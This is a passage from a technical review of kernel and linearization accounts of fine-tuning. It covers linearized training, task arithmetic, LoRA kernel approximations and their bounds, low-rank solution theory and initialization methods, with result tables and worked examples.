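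They motivate it with a bound on the training error. In kernel regression with a ridge term, the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ shrinks to a fraction σ/(σ + λ) of the target. The training error must therefore lie between two limits:

(σ‖Y‖/(σ + λ_max))² ≤ training error ≤ (σ‖Y‖/(σ + λ_min))²

The limits are far apart in practice. One of the listed kernels has a largest eigenvalue of 0.0025 and a smallest of about 0.00000007. With the same ridge term, its training error could be anywhere from 0.15% to 99.9% of ‖Y‖². The bound also covers only training error, not error on new examples.

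A low condition number isn't clearly better either. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues report that the smallest eigenvalue is almost always near zero, so the condition number mostly tracks the largest eigenvalue, λ_max. But a larger λ_max lowers the minimum possible training error, which if anything is good. A related problem is that their procedure for choosing layers picks the candidates that increase λ_max the least. Because adding trainable weights can never lower λ_max, this favors layers that contribute almost nothing to the kernel.

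The direct test of the predictor compares choices of which weights to train. The table shows the percent accuracy of four choices on each dataset after ten epochs.

| Dataset | Range of condition numbers | Range of accuracies | Accuracy at the lowest condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 2,320 to 11,618 | 73.15 to 73.44 | 73.25 |
| SST-2 | 451 to 6,792 | 82.68 to 83.60 | 83.60 |
| Yelp | 39 to 4,167 | 88.20 to 88.24 | 88.23 |
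| IMDb | 9.6 to 5,899 | 89.49 to 89.56 | 89.49 |

On IMDb, the condition number varies by a factor of about 600 while accuracy varies by 0.07 points. On Yelp, the choice of layers with the highest condition number has the best accuracy. Accuracy on SST-2 follows the predicted order exactly, but the best and worst choices differ by only eight of the 872 test reviews. These accuracy differences are too small to show that the condition number helps in choosing layers.

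Rahimi Afzal and colleagues acknowledge that the highest condition number doesn't go with the lowest accuracy. They argue that σ should change with the number and type of trainable weights, and that it is fairer to compare datasets for a fixed choice of layers. They call the correlation "perfect" when only layers 0 and 11 are trained, which is true of the loss but not of accuracy, since IMDb has both a higher condition number and a higher accuracy than Yelp. Even a perfect correlation would only rank four datasets by difficulty, which would not help someone with one dataset decide how to fine-tune on it.

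The condition numbers also look noisy. Adding a layer can't lower the condition number if the smallest eigenvalue is negligible, yet on IMDb, adding layer 5 to layers 0 and 11 lowers it from 5,899 to 1,277. Either the smallest eigenvalue matters there, or something else differed between the two measurements, such as the choice of the 32 examples. In a check with five random samples, the condition number varied between 26 and 37, which is too little to explain this drop.

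### Training the linearized model itself

Training the linearized model, f(x; θ₀) + ⟨φ(x), w⟩, makes linearity exact because only w changes. Computing φ(x) explicitly for every input and class would take a great deal of computation. But the model's output depends on φ(x) only through its inner product with w, called a Jacobian-vector product, which takes a single modified forward pass to compute.

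Each layer passes on its usual activation h and also the rate ḣ at which h would change if the weights moved from θ₀ in the direction w. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, with ΔW as the corresponding part of w, the rules are:

- activation: h → W h
- rate of change: ḣ → ΔW h + W ḣ

A nonlinearity multiplies the rate by its slope at the current activation. In the two-weight network with w = (0.6, 0.6) and x = 1, the first layer gives an activation of 1 and a rate of 0.6. The second gives an activation of 1 and a rate of 0.6·1 + 1·0.6 = 1.2. The linearized output is 1 + 1.2 = 2.2, as in the row for ρ = 3 above, while the real network with both weights at 1.6 outputs 2.56.

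Liu, Golatkar and Soatto (2023), in *Tangent Transformers for Composition, Privacy and Removal*, worked out these rules for the attention and normalization layers of a transformer. Running the linearized network takes more computation than running the original, but within the same order of magnitude. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Parameter Efficient Multi-task Model Fusion with Partial Linearization*, put the computation at two to three times that of ordinary fine-tuning and inference. The extra computation is still needed after training, because adding w to θ₀ and running the ordinary network would give a different function.

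Most of the accuracy comparisons come from image classification. *LQF* (Achille, Golatkar and colleagues, 2020) linearized a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. On the median dataset, test error was 47% higher with plain linearization than with ordinary fine-tuning, and 71% higher when only a new classifier was trained on frozen features. Three changes reduced the linearized model's error to 12% above that of ordinary fine-tuning.

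The first change, which mattered most, replaced the cross-entropy loss with squared error. The linearized output is an inner product over tens of millions of weights and can grow very large, which saturates the cross-entropy loss and leaves only the last layer learning effectively. Achille and colleagues also replaced the ReLU activations with leaky ReLUs, because a ReLU unit that is off has a zero gradient and a linearized model can't switch it back on. Finally, they used an approximation of the loss's curvature to take larger steps in flat directions.

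The last change compensates for the fixed curvature of a linearized model trained with squared error. In the paper's example, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature fell from 1,482 to 180 during ordinary fine-tuning, which made the problem easier to optimize.

These results suggest that much of the accuracy lost through plain linearization came from poor optimization. That agrees with Wei and colleagues' kernel regressions on images, which recovered most of the benefit of fine-tuning by solving for the coefficients instead of training step by step. Achille and colleagues' linearized model beat ordinary fine-tuning when there was very little data, which they attribute to the regularizing effect of linearity.

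Liu and colleagues compared linearized and ordinary fine-tuning of a vision transformer on seven image datasets. With the last seven attention blocks trainable, the linearized model averaged 84.5% accuracy and the ordinary one 85.5%, but the gap varied widely by dataset. The linearized model was ahead on Stanford Dogs (91.6% to 84.8%) and behind on aircraft types (60.5% to 77.7%) and car models (71.3% to 75.6%). The aircraft and car datasets are the furthest from ImageNet, so a linear model seems to do well when the pretrained features already suit the task and badly when they need to change. On the other five datasets, a classifier on frozen features came within 1.6 points of the linearized model, so linearized training of the attention blocks added little.

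### Adding and removing tasks

Researchers still use linearized models partly because their weight changes can be added and subtracted. A task vector is the difference between the fine-tuned and pretrained weights, τ = θ* − θ₀. Task arithmetic adds several task vectors to the pretrained weights to get a model that can do several tasks, or subtracts one to make the model worse at the corresponding task.

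In an ordinary network, weight changes interact. Starting from weights (1, 1) in the two-weight network, the task vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) each raise the output from 1 to 2. Adding both gives 4, not 3. Subtraction isn't the mirror image of addition either. The task vector (1, 1) raises the output by 3 when added, but lowers it by only 1 when subtracted. In the linearized model there are no products of changes:

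f_lin(x; θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂) = f(x; θ₀) + ⟨φ(x), τ₁⟩ + ⟨φ(x), τ₂⟩

Under linearity, each task vector contributes the same amount to the output whether or not the others are present. This makes interference between tasks predictable, but a task vector can still change the output on inputs from other tasks. If plain gradient steps produced τ₂, its effect on an input x from task 1 is a weighted sum of the kernel values between x and task 2's training examples. Adding τ₂ leaves the output on x nearly unchanged only if these kernel values are close to zero or the terms of the sum cancel out.

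*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) tested this on CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with text. It compared three ways to get a combined model from eight image-classification tasks. The table shows results for the smallest (ViT-B/32) and largest (ViT-L/14) of three models. It gives the average accuracy in percent after adding all eight task vectors, and the accuracy on a task after subtracting its vector. For subtraction, lower is better, and the models had to keep 95% of their accuracy on ImageNet.

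| Method | Eight tasks added, ViT-B/32 | Eight tasks added, ViT-L/14 | One task subtracted, ViT-B/32 | One task subtracted, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48.4 | 64.4 | 48.4 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 | 85.1 | 24.0 | 18.0 |
| Ordinary task vectors in the Taylor expansion | 57.1 | 75.2 | 14.8 | 12.1 |
| Training the linearized model | 76.5 | 88.5 | 10.9 | 7.9 |

Training the linearized model gave the best results in all four columns. Putting ordinary task vectors into the Taylor expansion did much worse at addition, because CLIP's ordinary fine-tuning wasn't linear. The Taylor expansion also lost a lot of accuracy on single tasks, while linearized training lost little. On ViT-B/32, the average single-task accuracy was roughly 93% for ordinary fine-tuning, 90% for linearized training and 70% for the Taylor expansion, estimated by dividing the combined accuracies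 by the normalized ones that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues report.

Linearized training had a smaller advantage in the largest model, at 3.4 points for addition compared with 5.1 in the smallest. Larger ordinary models also separated tasks better, so linearization may help less as models grow.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task arithmetic needs only weight disentanglement, which means that each task vector changes the network's outputs only on its own task's inputs. A network can have this property near its pretrained weights without being linear. Pretraining seems to create it. When they fine-tuned randomly initialized ViT-B/32 networks and added the task vectors, average accuracy was 5.5%, compared with 5.3% before any training. For a pretrained CLIP model, they also found that the kernel's eigenfunctions for a satellite-image task were concentrated on satellite images and much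 weaker on photos of cars, so the kernel values between the two tasks were small.

Linear models also allow the influence of particular data to be removed exactly. Liu and colleagues split each training set into shards, trained a separate linearized model on each and averaged the weights. In a linear model, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs, so subtracting a shard's weights removes everything the model learned from that shard. Sharding lowers accuracy, because averaging models trained on small shards isn't the same as training one model on all the data. When they trained only the last attention block, average accuracy on the seven image datasets fell from 84.3% with no sharding to 81.3% with 10 shards and 75.7% with 50. Averaging ordinary fine-tuned models gave 72.2% with 10 shards and 62.2% with 50.

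### Linearized training of language models

For language models, the evidence on merging is less encouraging. Tang and colleagues made linearization more efficient by linearizing only the weights that LoRA adds. They fine-tuned Flan-T5-Base, a text-to-text language model, separately on seven language tasks and then merged the resulting models for every combination of tasks. The table gives each merged model's score as a fraction of the score of a model trained on one task alone, averaged over the combinations.

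| Training method | Simple average | Task arithmetic | Ties-merging | LoraHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| LoRA | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Linearized LoRA | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Linearized LoRA beat ordinary LoRA by 0.03 to 0.05 with three of the four merging methods, and lost by 0.01 with simple averaging. The standard deviation of the scores across combinations was 0.05 to 0.08. On CLIP image models, linearizing LoRA brought gains of 0.08 to 0.13. Tang and colleagues write that linearized LoRA exceeds full fine-tuning under task arithmetic and ties-merging, but on the language tasks full fine-tuning is ahead with both.

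The best merged models kept only about a third of single-task performance on average. Scores relative to single-task performance can also make a method look better than it is if its single-task models are weak. On ViT-B/32, for example, the Taylor expansion had a higher relative score than ordinary fine-tuning (81.9% versus 76.5%), although its absolute accuracy was 14 points lower.

More recent papers extend the same tools in language modeling. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) uses linearized fine-tuning to compute task vectors for models such as GPT-2, in order to compare fine-tuning tasks and choose a varied set. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) includes language experiments with T5-base and describes the linearized regime as central to task arithmetic. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) starts from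 the linear approximation, which it describes as empirically supported for pretrained language models. That is too strong for LoRA on full datasets, given how far the SST-2 runs of Rahimi Afzal and colleagues departed from linearity. A method that trains the linearized model doesn't need the approximation to hold, because it never runs the original network at the new weights.

*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) applies linearized training to human preferences, using direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The base model stays frozen, and a separate weight change is learned for each objective. The forward pass adds the effect of that change through one Jacobian-vector product. In principle, a user could then combine objectives by choosing how much of each weight change to apply.

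In a linearized language model, the scores of possible next words change linearly with the weights, but the generated text does not. The model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so adding two weight changes multiplies their effects on the odds between two words. Each sampled word then affects all the later ones. Halving a weight change therefore halves its effect on every score in a given context, but may not halve its effect on the model's behavior.

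## LoRA and other low-dimensional updates

Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so practitioners often train only a small set of added or selected weights. The most common method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and adds a product of two thin matrices, BA, to it. For a 768 × 768 matrix in RoBERTa-base and a rank r of 8, B is 768 × 8 and A is 8 × 768, so LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. One factor starts at zero, so BA is zero and the model is initially identical to the pretrained one.

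Malladi and colleagues offer an explanation for why LoRA works about as well as full fine-tuning, even though it restricts the update. They argue that if full fine-tuning behaves like kernel regression, then LoRA does too, with almost the same kernel.

### The LoRA kernel

Consider one layer of the network. Let u be the vector that enters the layer and g the derivative of the model's output with respect to the vector that leaves it. In full fine-tuning, the part of the tangent features that belongs to W is the matrix g uᵀ. With LoRA, the layer computes Wu + BAu, and the chain rule gives

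- gradient for B: g (Au)ᵀ
- gradient for A: (Bᵀg) uᵀ

In the usual set-up, A starts with random entries and B starts at zero. The gradient for A is then zero, and the gradient for B is the full gradient with u replaced by its random projection Au, a vector of only r numbers. For two inputs, with u′ and g′ belonging to the other input, this layer's contribution to the kernel is

- full fine-tuning: ⟨g, g′⟩ · ⟨u, u′⟩
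- LoRA: ⟨g, g′⟩ · ⟨Au, Au′⟩

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a standard result about random projections, implies that ⟨Au, Au′⟩ is close to ⟨u, u′⟩ if r is large enough. The required r does not depend on the dimension of u. The two kernels have the same scale only if the entries of A have variance 1/r. Any other variance multiplies the LoRA kernel by a constant, which has the same effect as changing the learning rate.

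Malladi and colleagues are inconsistent about which factor starts at zero. Their definition makes B random and A zero, but their proof sketch and detailed proof make A random and B zero, as above. If B is the random factor, the gradient for B is zero and the projection applies to g instead of u, so the kernel becomes ⟨Bᵀg, Bᵀg′⟩ · ⟨u, u′⟩. The lemma applies equally well to either vector, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the conclusion.

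### How large the error is at realistic ranks

For a single layer, the LoRA kernel of an input with itself equals the full kernel's value times ‖Au‖²/‖u‖². With Gaussian entries, that factor has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √(2/r). At rank 8 the standard deviation is 0.5, so in about 70% of random draws the LoRA entry is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the full value.

Two things reduce the error. First, a transformer applies the same matrix at every token position, so the gradient is a sum of terms g uᵀ, one for each position. If the sum amounts to two equally large, orthogonal pieces, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to 0.35. Second, practitioners usually apply LoRA to many matrices, each with its own random A. Adapting the query and value matrices in all 12 layers of RoBERTa-base, for example, gives 24 adapted matrices. If all 24 contribute equally to the kernel, the error of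 the total is 0.5/√24, or about 0.1, but if one matrix dominates, the error stays near 0.5.

When two inputs are unrelated, so that u and u′ are orthogonal, the layer contributes nothing to the full kernel between them. At rank 8, the LoRA version is typically off by 0.35 times ‖u‖‖u′‖ (multiplied by ⟨g, g′⟩, as before). Averaging over 24 matrices reduces the factor to about 0.07. Even an error this small can matter, because kernel regression inverts the kernel matrix, and the inverse is most sensitive to errors along the directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

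The formal guarantee is much weaker than these typical errors. Malladi and colleagues assume that the squared lengths of g and u never exceed a constant c. For N training examples and one layer, the chance that any kernel entry is off by c²ε or more is then at most

4N² · exp(−(ε² − ε³) r/4)

With 32 examples and rank 8, this bound is above 3,000 for every ε between 0 and 1, so it is uninformative, because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 for some ε only if the rank is at least 225. For it to guarantee an error of at most 0.1c² with 95% probability, the rank would have to be about 5,000, but a 768 × 768 matrix can't have a rank above 768.

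For LoRA in L matrices, the exponent is L times larger, and the error is measured relative to Lc². With 24 matrices, an error of 0.1 requires rank 210. At rank 8 the bound is above 3, so the theorem doesn't cover the ranks people commonly use. The typical error of 0.1 is better evidence that the kernels are similar, though it is an estimate under idealized assumptions.

The theorem also needs the LoRA run itself to show kernel behavior. To prove this, Malladi and colleagues treat A and B as ordinary hidden weight matrices and apply their natural-task theorem. They assume that the rank grows in proportion to the network's width, whereas practitioners usually keep the rank small even for wide models. They note that the theorem explains LoRA's success only where full fine-tuning already behaves like kernel regression, so they consider it meaningful only for fine-tuning with a prompt and SGD.

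### Adam and LoRA

Most LoRA training uses Adam, and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma preserves inner products of vectors, not of their signs. The sign kernel therefore changes in character. With sign steps, the layer compares its inputs through ⟨Au, sign(Au′)⟩, whose average over random A is

√(2r/π) · ⟨u, u′⟩ / ‖u′‖

Apart from the scaling, this is the ordinary inner product again. When the vectors (3, 0.01) and (0.01, 3) are layer inputs, sign steps on the full matrix again treat them as just as similar to each other as each is to itself. With LoRA, their average similarity to each other is less than 1% of each one's similarity to itself. The random projection mixes the coordinates before the optimizer takes signs, which on average removes this part of the spillover between unrelated inputs. At rank 8, individual draws of the projection still give similarities that vary widely around the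 average.

Under SGD, the gradient for the factor A is proportional to B, so A barely moves while B is small. Adam discards the size of gradients, so once B has taken its first step, the entries of A start moving about as fast as those of B. The approximation that A stays at its random starting value is therefore less reliable with Adam.

### Tests on six tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested the LoRA kernel on six of their 14 tasks, all with prompts and SGD. The table gives F1 for QQP and accuracy for the rest, with 64 examples per class.

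| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA fine-tuning | Full kernel | LoRA kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 89.7 | 90.0 | 89.2 | 89.2 |
| MR | 85.6 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 85.7 |
| CR | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| QNLI | 72.8 | 73.8 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| RTE | 68.9 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 63.5 |
| QQP | 69.2 | 68.3 | 66.4 | 63.9 |

LoRA fine-tuning scores within a point of full fine-tuning on every task. On the three review tasks, both kinds of fine-tuning and their kernels score within about a point of each other. On the three tasks with pairs of texts, the LoRA kernel scores 4 to 8 points below LoRA fine-tuning. This gap is larger than the one between the full kernel and full fine-tuning, so on these tasks kernel regression describes LoRA even less well than it describes full fine-tuning.

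With 16 examples per class, the two kernels again agree closely on the reviews. LoRA fine-tuning, however, scores 5 points below full fine-tuning on QNLI (57.1 against 62.1) and about 2 points below it on RTE and QQP. The standard deviations across draws are around 3 points, so only the QNLI gap is larger than the variation between draws, and not by much.

Malladi and colleagues read the results as support for their theorem. The results do support it for sentiment. However, similar scores are indirect evidence, because the theorem is about the entries of the kernel matrix. Comparing the entries of the two matrices at several ranks would test it directly. The six tasks also leave out TREC, MNLI and SNLI, where kernel regression did worst.

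### Training in a random subspace

A simpler low-dimensional method uses a fixed random matrix Π with as many rows as the model has weights and only s columns. The weights become θ₀ + Πz, and training adjusts only the s numbers in z. Earlier researchers used this method to measure a task's "intrinsic dimension", roughly how many trainable numbers the task needs.

The tangent features for z are Πᵀφ(x), a random projection of the full tangent features, so the same lemma applies. Malladi and colleagues prove that when the entries of Π have variance 1/s, the kernel changes little if s is at least of order log N/ε². This bound doesn't depend on the number of weights in the model, which helps explain how a few hundred or a few thousand random directions could be enough to fine-tune a model with 125 million weights.

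The estimate for a diagonal entry again has a standard deviation of √(2/s), which is 0.1 for s = 200. But the kernel matrix now has rank at most s, so with more than s training examples the linearized model can't fit arbitrary labels, no matter how small the average error in the kernel is.

The argument is also somewhat hard to reconcile with using intrinsic dimension to measure a task's difficulty, because log N/ε² depends on the size of the dataset and the tolerance but not on the task. If tasks with datasets of equal size need very different values of s, either some tasks depend more on small eigenvalues or training on them leaves the kernel regime.

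### The product BA is quadratic

In random-subspace training, the weight change Πz is linear in z, so a model that is linear in its weights is also linear in z. But LoRA's weight change BA is the product of two trainable matrices, so the same model is not linear in the LoRA factors.

In the simplest example, the model is f(x) = (1 + b·a)·x, where the weight 1 is frozen and a and b are trained. They start at a = 1 and b = 0, and training uses the input x = 1 with squared loss and small steps. Full fine-tuning would train the single weight directly, so the model would be exactly linear in its parameter and the kernel would never change. The kernel for a and b is (a² + b²)·x·x′, which changes as a and b change.

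| | Target 1.1 | Target 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a and b | 1.005 and 0.0995 | 1.88 and 1.59 |
| Kernel coefficient, before and after | 1 and 1.02 | 1 and 6.08 |
| Share of the change that the expansion in a and b captures | 99.5% | 53% |

For the larger target, the kernel grows sixfold, whereas full fine-tuning of the same model would keep it constant. The kernel changes less when the random factor starts larger. If a starts at 3 instead of 1, the kernel coefficient for target 4 rises only from 9 to 10.8. A larger A keeps LoRA closer to kernel training because a small change in B is enough to produce the required output. Larger output weights similarly reduce the feature change needed in standard fine-tuning.

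The phrase "LoRA in the kernel regime" can refer to two different assumptions. The calculation with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma assumes that the model is approximately linear in A and B. A weaker assumption is that the model is approximately linear in the weight change BA, with no limit on how far A and B move.

### Low-rank solutions of a linearized model

Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, adopt the weaker assumption. They replace the network with f(x; θ₀) + ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), BA⟩ without linearizing the product BA. They object that the Johnson–Lindenstrauss account treats A as an essentially fixed source of random features, which ignores that A can learn and requires a rank that grows like 1/ε².

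When the product of A and B is kept, the loss is not convex in A and B, so gradient descent might in principle get stuck in a spurious local minimum, which is better than all nearby points but worse than the best solution. Jang and colleagues prove two results for N training examples with K outputs each (K = 1 for a two-class task).

The first result is that if the linearized loss of full fine-tuning has a minimum, it has a minimizer whose rank r satisfies r(r + 1)/2 ≤ KN. The linearized loss depends on the weight change only through KN numbers, the model's outputs on the training examples. A minimizer of higher rank can be adjusted in more ways than there are outputs to hold fixed, so one can move it in a direction that leaves the loss unchanged until its rank drops, and repeat until the bound holds.

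A small example adapted from theirs shows how the number of conditions bounds the rank a solution needs. The weight change is a 2 × 2 matrix with first row (w, x) and second row (y, z). If the training data require only z = −4 and x = −y, there are two conditions, so the theorem guarantees a rank-one solution. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (−2, −4) is one such solution, because its second row is −2 times its first. If the data instead require w = 1, z = 4 and x = −y, the determinant is 4 + y², which is never zero, so every solution has rank two. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows rank two when there are three conditions.

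They also show that if the LoRA rank satisfies r(r + 1)/2 > KN, the loss, after a small perturbation, has no spurious local minima, so gradient descent, if it converges, almost surely converges to a global minimum. The table gives the smallest rank that meets this condition for a few cases.

| Dataset | K × N | Smallest sufficient rank |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, 16 examples each | 32 | 8 |
| MNLI, 16 examples per class | 144 | 17 |
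| Two classes, 512 examples each | 1,024 | 45 |
| MNLI, 512 examples per class | 4,608 | 96 |
| Two classes, 100,000 examples in total | 100,000 | 447 |

For very small datasets, ordinary LoRA ranks meet the condition, a clear improvement on the Johnson–Lindenstrauss bound. For full-size datasets, the required ranks are again far above those commonly used. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so LoRA at a lower rank may still find good solutions.

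The result depends on the linearization, which Jang and colleagues justify by citing the 14-task experiment. They first describe the experiment accurately, as showing kernel behavior in many tasks but not all. They later restate it as an "observation" that prompt-based fine-tuning stays in the kernel regime, without mentioning exceptions. Only eight of the 14 tasks showed kernel behavior. The result also assumes that gradient descent converges. Junsu Kim, Jaeyeon Kim and Ryu extended the analysis in 2025 and acknowledged in their title that training can fail: LoRA training "provably converges to a low-rank global minimum or it fails loudly".

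LoRA on a linearized network is generally not kernel regression. Kernel regression, like plain gradient descent on all the weights, picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared weight changes. LoRA with weight decay, which shrinks A and B toward zero, instead penalizes the nuclear norm of the weight change BA, which is the sum of its singular values. Jang and colleagues point this out using the known identity that a matrix's nuclear norm equals half the summed squares of the entries of A and B, minimized over all ways to factor the matrix as BA.

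Full fine-tuning and LoRA with weight decay can select different solutions because they penalize weight changes differently. Suppose two weight changes both fit the data, one with singular values 1 and 1 and the other with 1.5 and 0. Full fine-tuning would select the first, which has the smaller sum of squared singular values (2 versus 2.25). LoRA with weight decay would select the second, which has the smaller nuclear norm, or sum of singular values (1.5 versus 2). The two methods can therefore make different predictions on new inputs, even though they train the same linearized network on the same data. The kernel formula describes only full fine-tuning, or LoRA when its factors barely move.

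### When the task needs a large change

Linearity in BA can also fail. Dayi and Chen (2024), in *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels*, built a model in which one number controls the size of the deviation from linearity.

Their pretrained network has two layers and m neurons, f(x) = λᵀσ(Wx), where σ is the activation function, the rows of W have length 1, and x is a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers. The training labels come from a "teacher", which is the same network with a rank-one change to its weights:

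W* = W + ξ c uᵀ

Here u is a unit vector in input space, c is a unit vector with one entry per neuron, and ξ sets the size of the change. Each neuron's weight vector moves by ξ/√m in the direction u or its opposite. Fine-tuning starts from W and must find u.

When ξ is close to zero, the teacher is nearly linear in the weight change and training is lazy. When ξ is very large, the pretrained weights hardly matter and the problem becomes learning a new feature from scratch. Increasing ξ therefore moves training from the kernel regime to feature learning without changing the architecture or the rank of the update.

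Dayi and Chen prove that online SGD, which uses a fresh example at each step, finds u in two cases between these extremes. If the rows of W are orthogonal, ξ can be as large as a small constant times √m, which makes the change comparable in size to W itself. SGD then needs about d·m⁴/δ⁴ steps, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a squared alignment of 1 − δ with u. If the rows are merely not too similar, the result holds for ξ = 1 and takes about d·m³/δ⁴ steps. Even at ξ = 1, the linearized model's error stays above a fixed level, while SGD on the real network can make the error as small as desired.

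The proof follows the alignment q between the current guess and the true direction u. Ignoring noise, one step changes it to

q + η · s(q) · (1 − q²)

where η is the learning rate and s(q) is the strength of the pull toward u. If s(q) always stays above some positive number, q approaches 1 at a steady geometric rate. Most of the work in the proof goes into showing that it does.

A random guess in d dimensions starts with an alignment of about 1/√d, so the pull near q = 0 determines how long training takes. When a single neuron with a cubic activation (the third Hermite polynomial) learns u from scratch, the pull grows like q², so with d = 2,000 it starts at about 1/2,000 of its full strength. In fine-tuning, the pretrained neurons keep the pull well away from zero at the start, whatever the activation. Fine-tuning is easy here because the existing features give the gradient a useful direction,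 even though the training is nonlinear. The kernel view instead attributes this ease to the small distance the weights have to move.

Dayi and Chen also give an example in which fine-tuning takes a number of steps roughly proportional to d, while a broad class of algorithms needs either about d^(p/2) queries or extremely precise ones to learn the same teacher from scratch. Here p, the degree of the activation, can be any whole number above 2.

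In Dayi and Chen's simulations with 2,000 input dimensions and 50 neurons, LoRA-style training reached a low loss with ξ of order √m, and the linearized network did not. When they trained both factors together, the network learned u first and learned c only once u was mostly right. In other simulations, training stalled for longer near the start as ξ grew. Dayi and Chen expect training to become difficult around ξ = d^¼·√m, though they haven't proved it. For the simulated network with d = 1,000 and m = 20, that is about 25, more than five times the size of W.

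The theorems need strong assumptions. The direction u must be orthogonal to all the pretrained weight vectors, the entries of c must have equal size and random signs, and the student's own copy of c stays frozen at a random value. Because this copy is frozen, the weight change is linear in the trained vector, so the nonlinearity comes from the network's activation function and not from the product of two factors that Jang and colleagues study. Dayi and Chen's simulations suggest that the other assumptions matter less in practice than in the proofs. Still, a two-layer network with Gaussian inputs is very different from a transformer, and nobody has measured a counterpart of ξ for real language tasks. The model offers a reason why few-shot sentiment tasks might be close to linear while training on a full dataset is not. Dayi and Chen consider the kernel approximation relevant mainly with a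 few dozen examples. The LoRA runs on full datasets that departed clearly from linearity in the distance-penalty experiments fit this view.

### Choosing better starting matrices

*Curvature-Guided LoRA* starts from the observation that LoRA often trains more slowly than full fine-tuning and ends up less accurate. By contrast, if LoRA with a random start reproduced the full kernel, choosing A and B more carefully would help little.

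The method chooses starting matrices A₀ and B₀ to make LoRA's predictions after training match those of full fine-tuning as closely as possible. It assumes linearity in the factors, so the trained weight change is B₀ΔA + ΔB·A₀, without the product ΔB·ΔA. For squared loss, both training methods then have closed-form solutions. Full fine-tuning can correct the pretrained model's errors on the training set only as far as the tangent features allow, and LoRA only as far as its smaller set of features allows. The starting matrices determine how much of full fine-tuning's correction LoRA misses.

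The solution uses a "whitened" gradient. One takes the gradient of the loss with respect to W and rescales it along each input and output direction by the square root of the curvature there. Directions with a large gradient but little effect on the predictions get less of the limited rank. Let s₁, s₂, … be the singular values of the whitened gradient in decreasing order. Under an approximation that splits the curvature into an input part and an output part, the mismatch between LoRA and full fine-tuning is at least

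√(s²₂ᵣ₊₁ + s²₂ᵣ₊₂ + …)

and suitable starting matrices reach this minimum. A rank-r update can cover 2r directions because both factors are nonzero at the start and each can cover r of them. With the usual start, B is zero and A contributes only random directions.

The mismatch measures disagreement only on the training examples. If the linearized LoRA model has enough trainable parameters to fit every training label, both methods fit the data perfectly, so the mismatch is zero for almost any starting matrices. The two can still disagree on new inputs. The criterion is therefore more useful for large datasets than for the few-shot setting, where the evidence for the kernel view is strongest.

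The experiments compared several LoRA variants with full fine-tuning on RoBERTa-base with a new classification layer. The LoRA updates had rank 8 and were applied to the query and value matrices. In the table, rsLoRA scales BA differently from ordinary LoRA, and LoRA+ uses different learning rates for B and A. The last column shows the version of the new method that starts from the unmodified pretrained weights. Scores are test accuracies in percent over three runs.

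| Task | Full fine-tuning | rsLoRA | LoRA+ | Curvature-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.9 | 84.9 | 85.3 | 84.5 |
| SST-2 | 94.0 | 92.9 | 92.5 | 93.3 |
| CoLA | 80.9 | 78.5 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| QNLI | 92.0 | 91.2 | 89.7 | 91.4 |
| MRPC | 87.3 | 78.1 | 82.8 | 85.0 |

Full fine-tuning was the most accurate on all five tasks. The new method closed most of the gap between ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning on the small datasets, CoLA and MRPC, but did slightly worse than ordinary LoRA on MNLI. Two rival methods that choose the starting matrices from the raw gradient did much worse on several tasks. One of them, LoRA-GA, scored exactly 69.12% on CoLA in every run, about what a model would get by always answering "grammatical". *Curvature-Guided LoRA* attributes this to noisy early gradients from the random classification layer.

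On LLaMA 2-7B, a much larger model that generates text, accuracy on grade-school math problems varied with the starting matrices, from 43.7% for LoRA-GA to 50.6% for rsLoRA and 56.1% for the new method. All the methods reached similar training losses, so they differed in how well they generalized. In kernel terms, different starting matrices amount to different kernels. The new method's matrices were derived with a linear approximation, but its better results don't show that the training itself was linear, which the experiments didn't test.

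### Similar scores, different weights

LoRA and full fine-tuning can have nearly the same kernel and still change the weights very differently. Suppose LoRA's matrix A has entries of variance 1/r and barely changes. If a gradient step in full fine-tuning would change W by ΔW, the same step with LoRA changes it by ΔW·AᵀA. The output on the training input changes by about the same amount, but for a 768 × 768 matrix the norm of the weight change is about √(1 + 769/r) times as large, or ten times at rank 8. Most of this extra change acts on directions unrelated to the training input, where it adds random changes to the output.

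For the same change in output, LoRA moves the weights W further than full fine-tuning does, which in principle could make the nonlinear terms larger. How far the weights move is therefore not a fair way to compare how lazy the two methods are.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence* (Shuttleworth et al., 2024) compared the singular vectors of language models' weight matrices before and after fine-tuning. LoRA, unlike full fine-tuning, produced new singular vectors with large singular values that did not resemble any in the pretrained matrix. Shuttleworth et al. called these intruder dimensions. Models with them performed about as well on the target task as fully fine-tuned models but became worse at modelling the pretraining data. Higher ranks with a suitable scaling brought LoRA closer to full fine-tuning.

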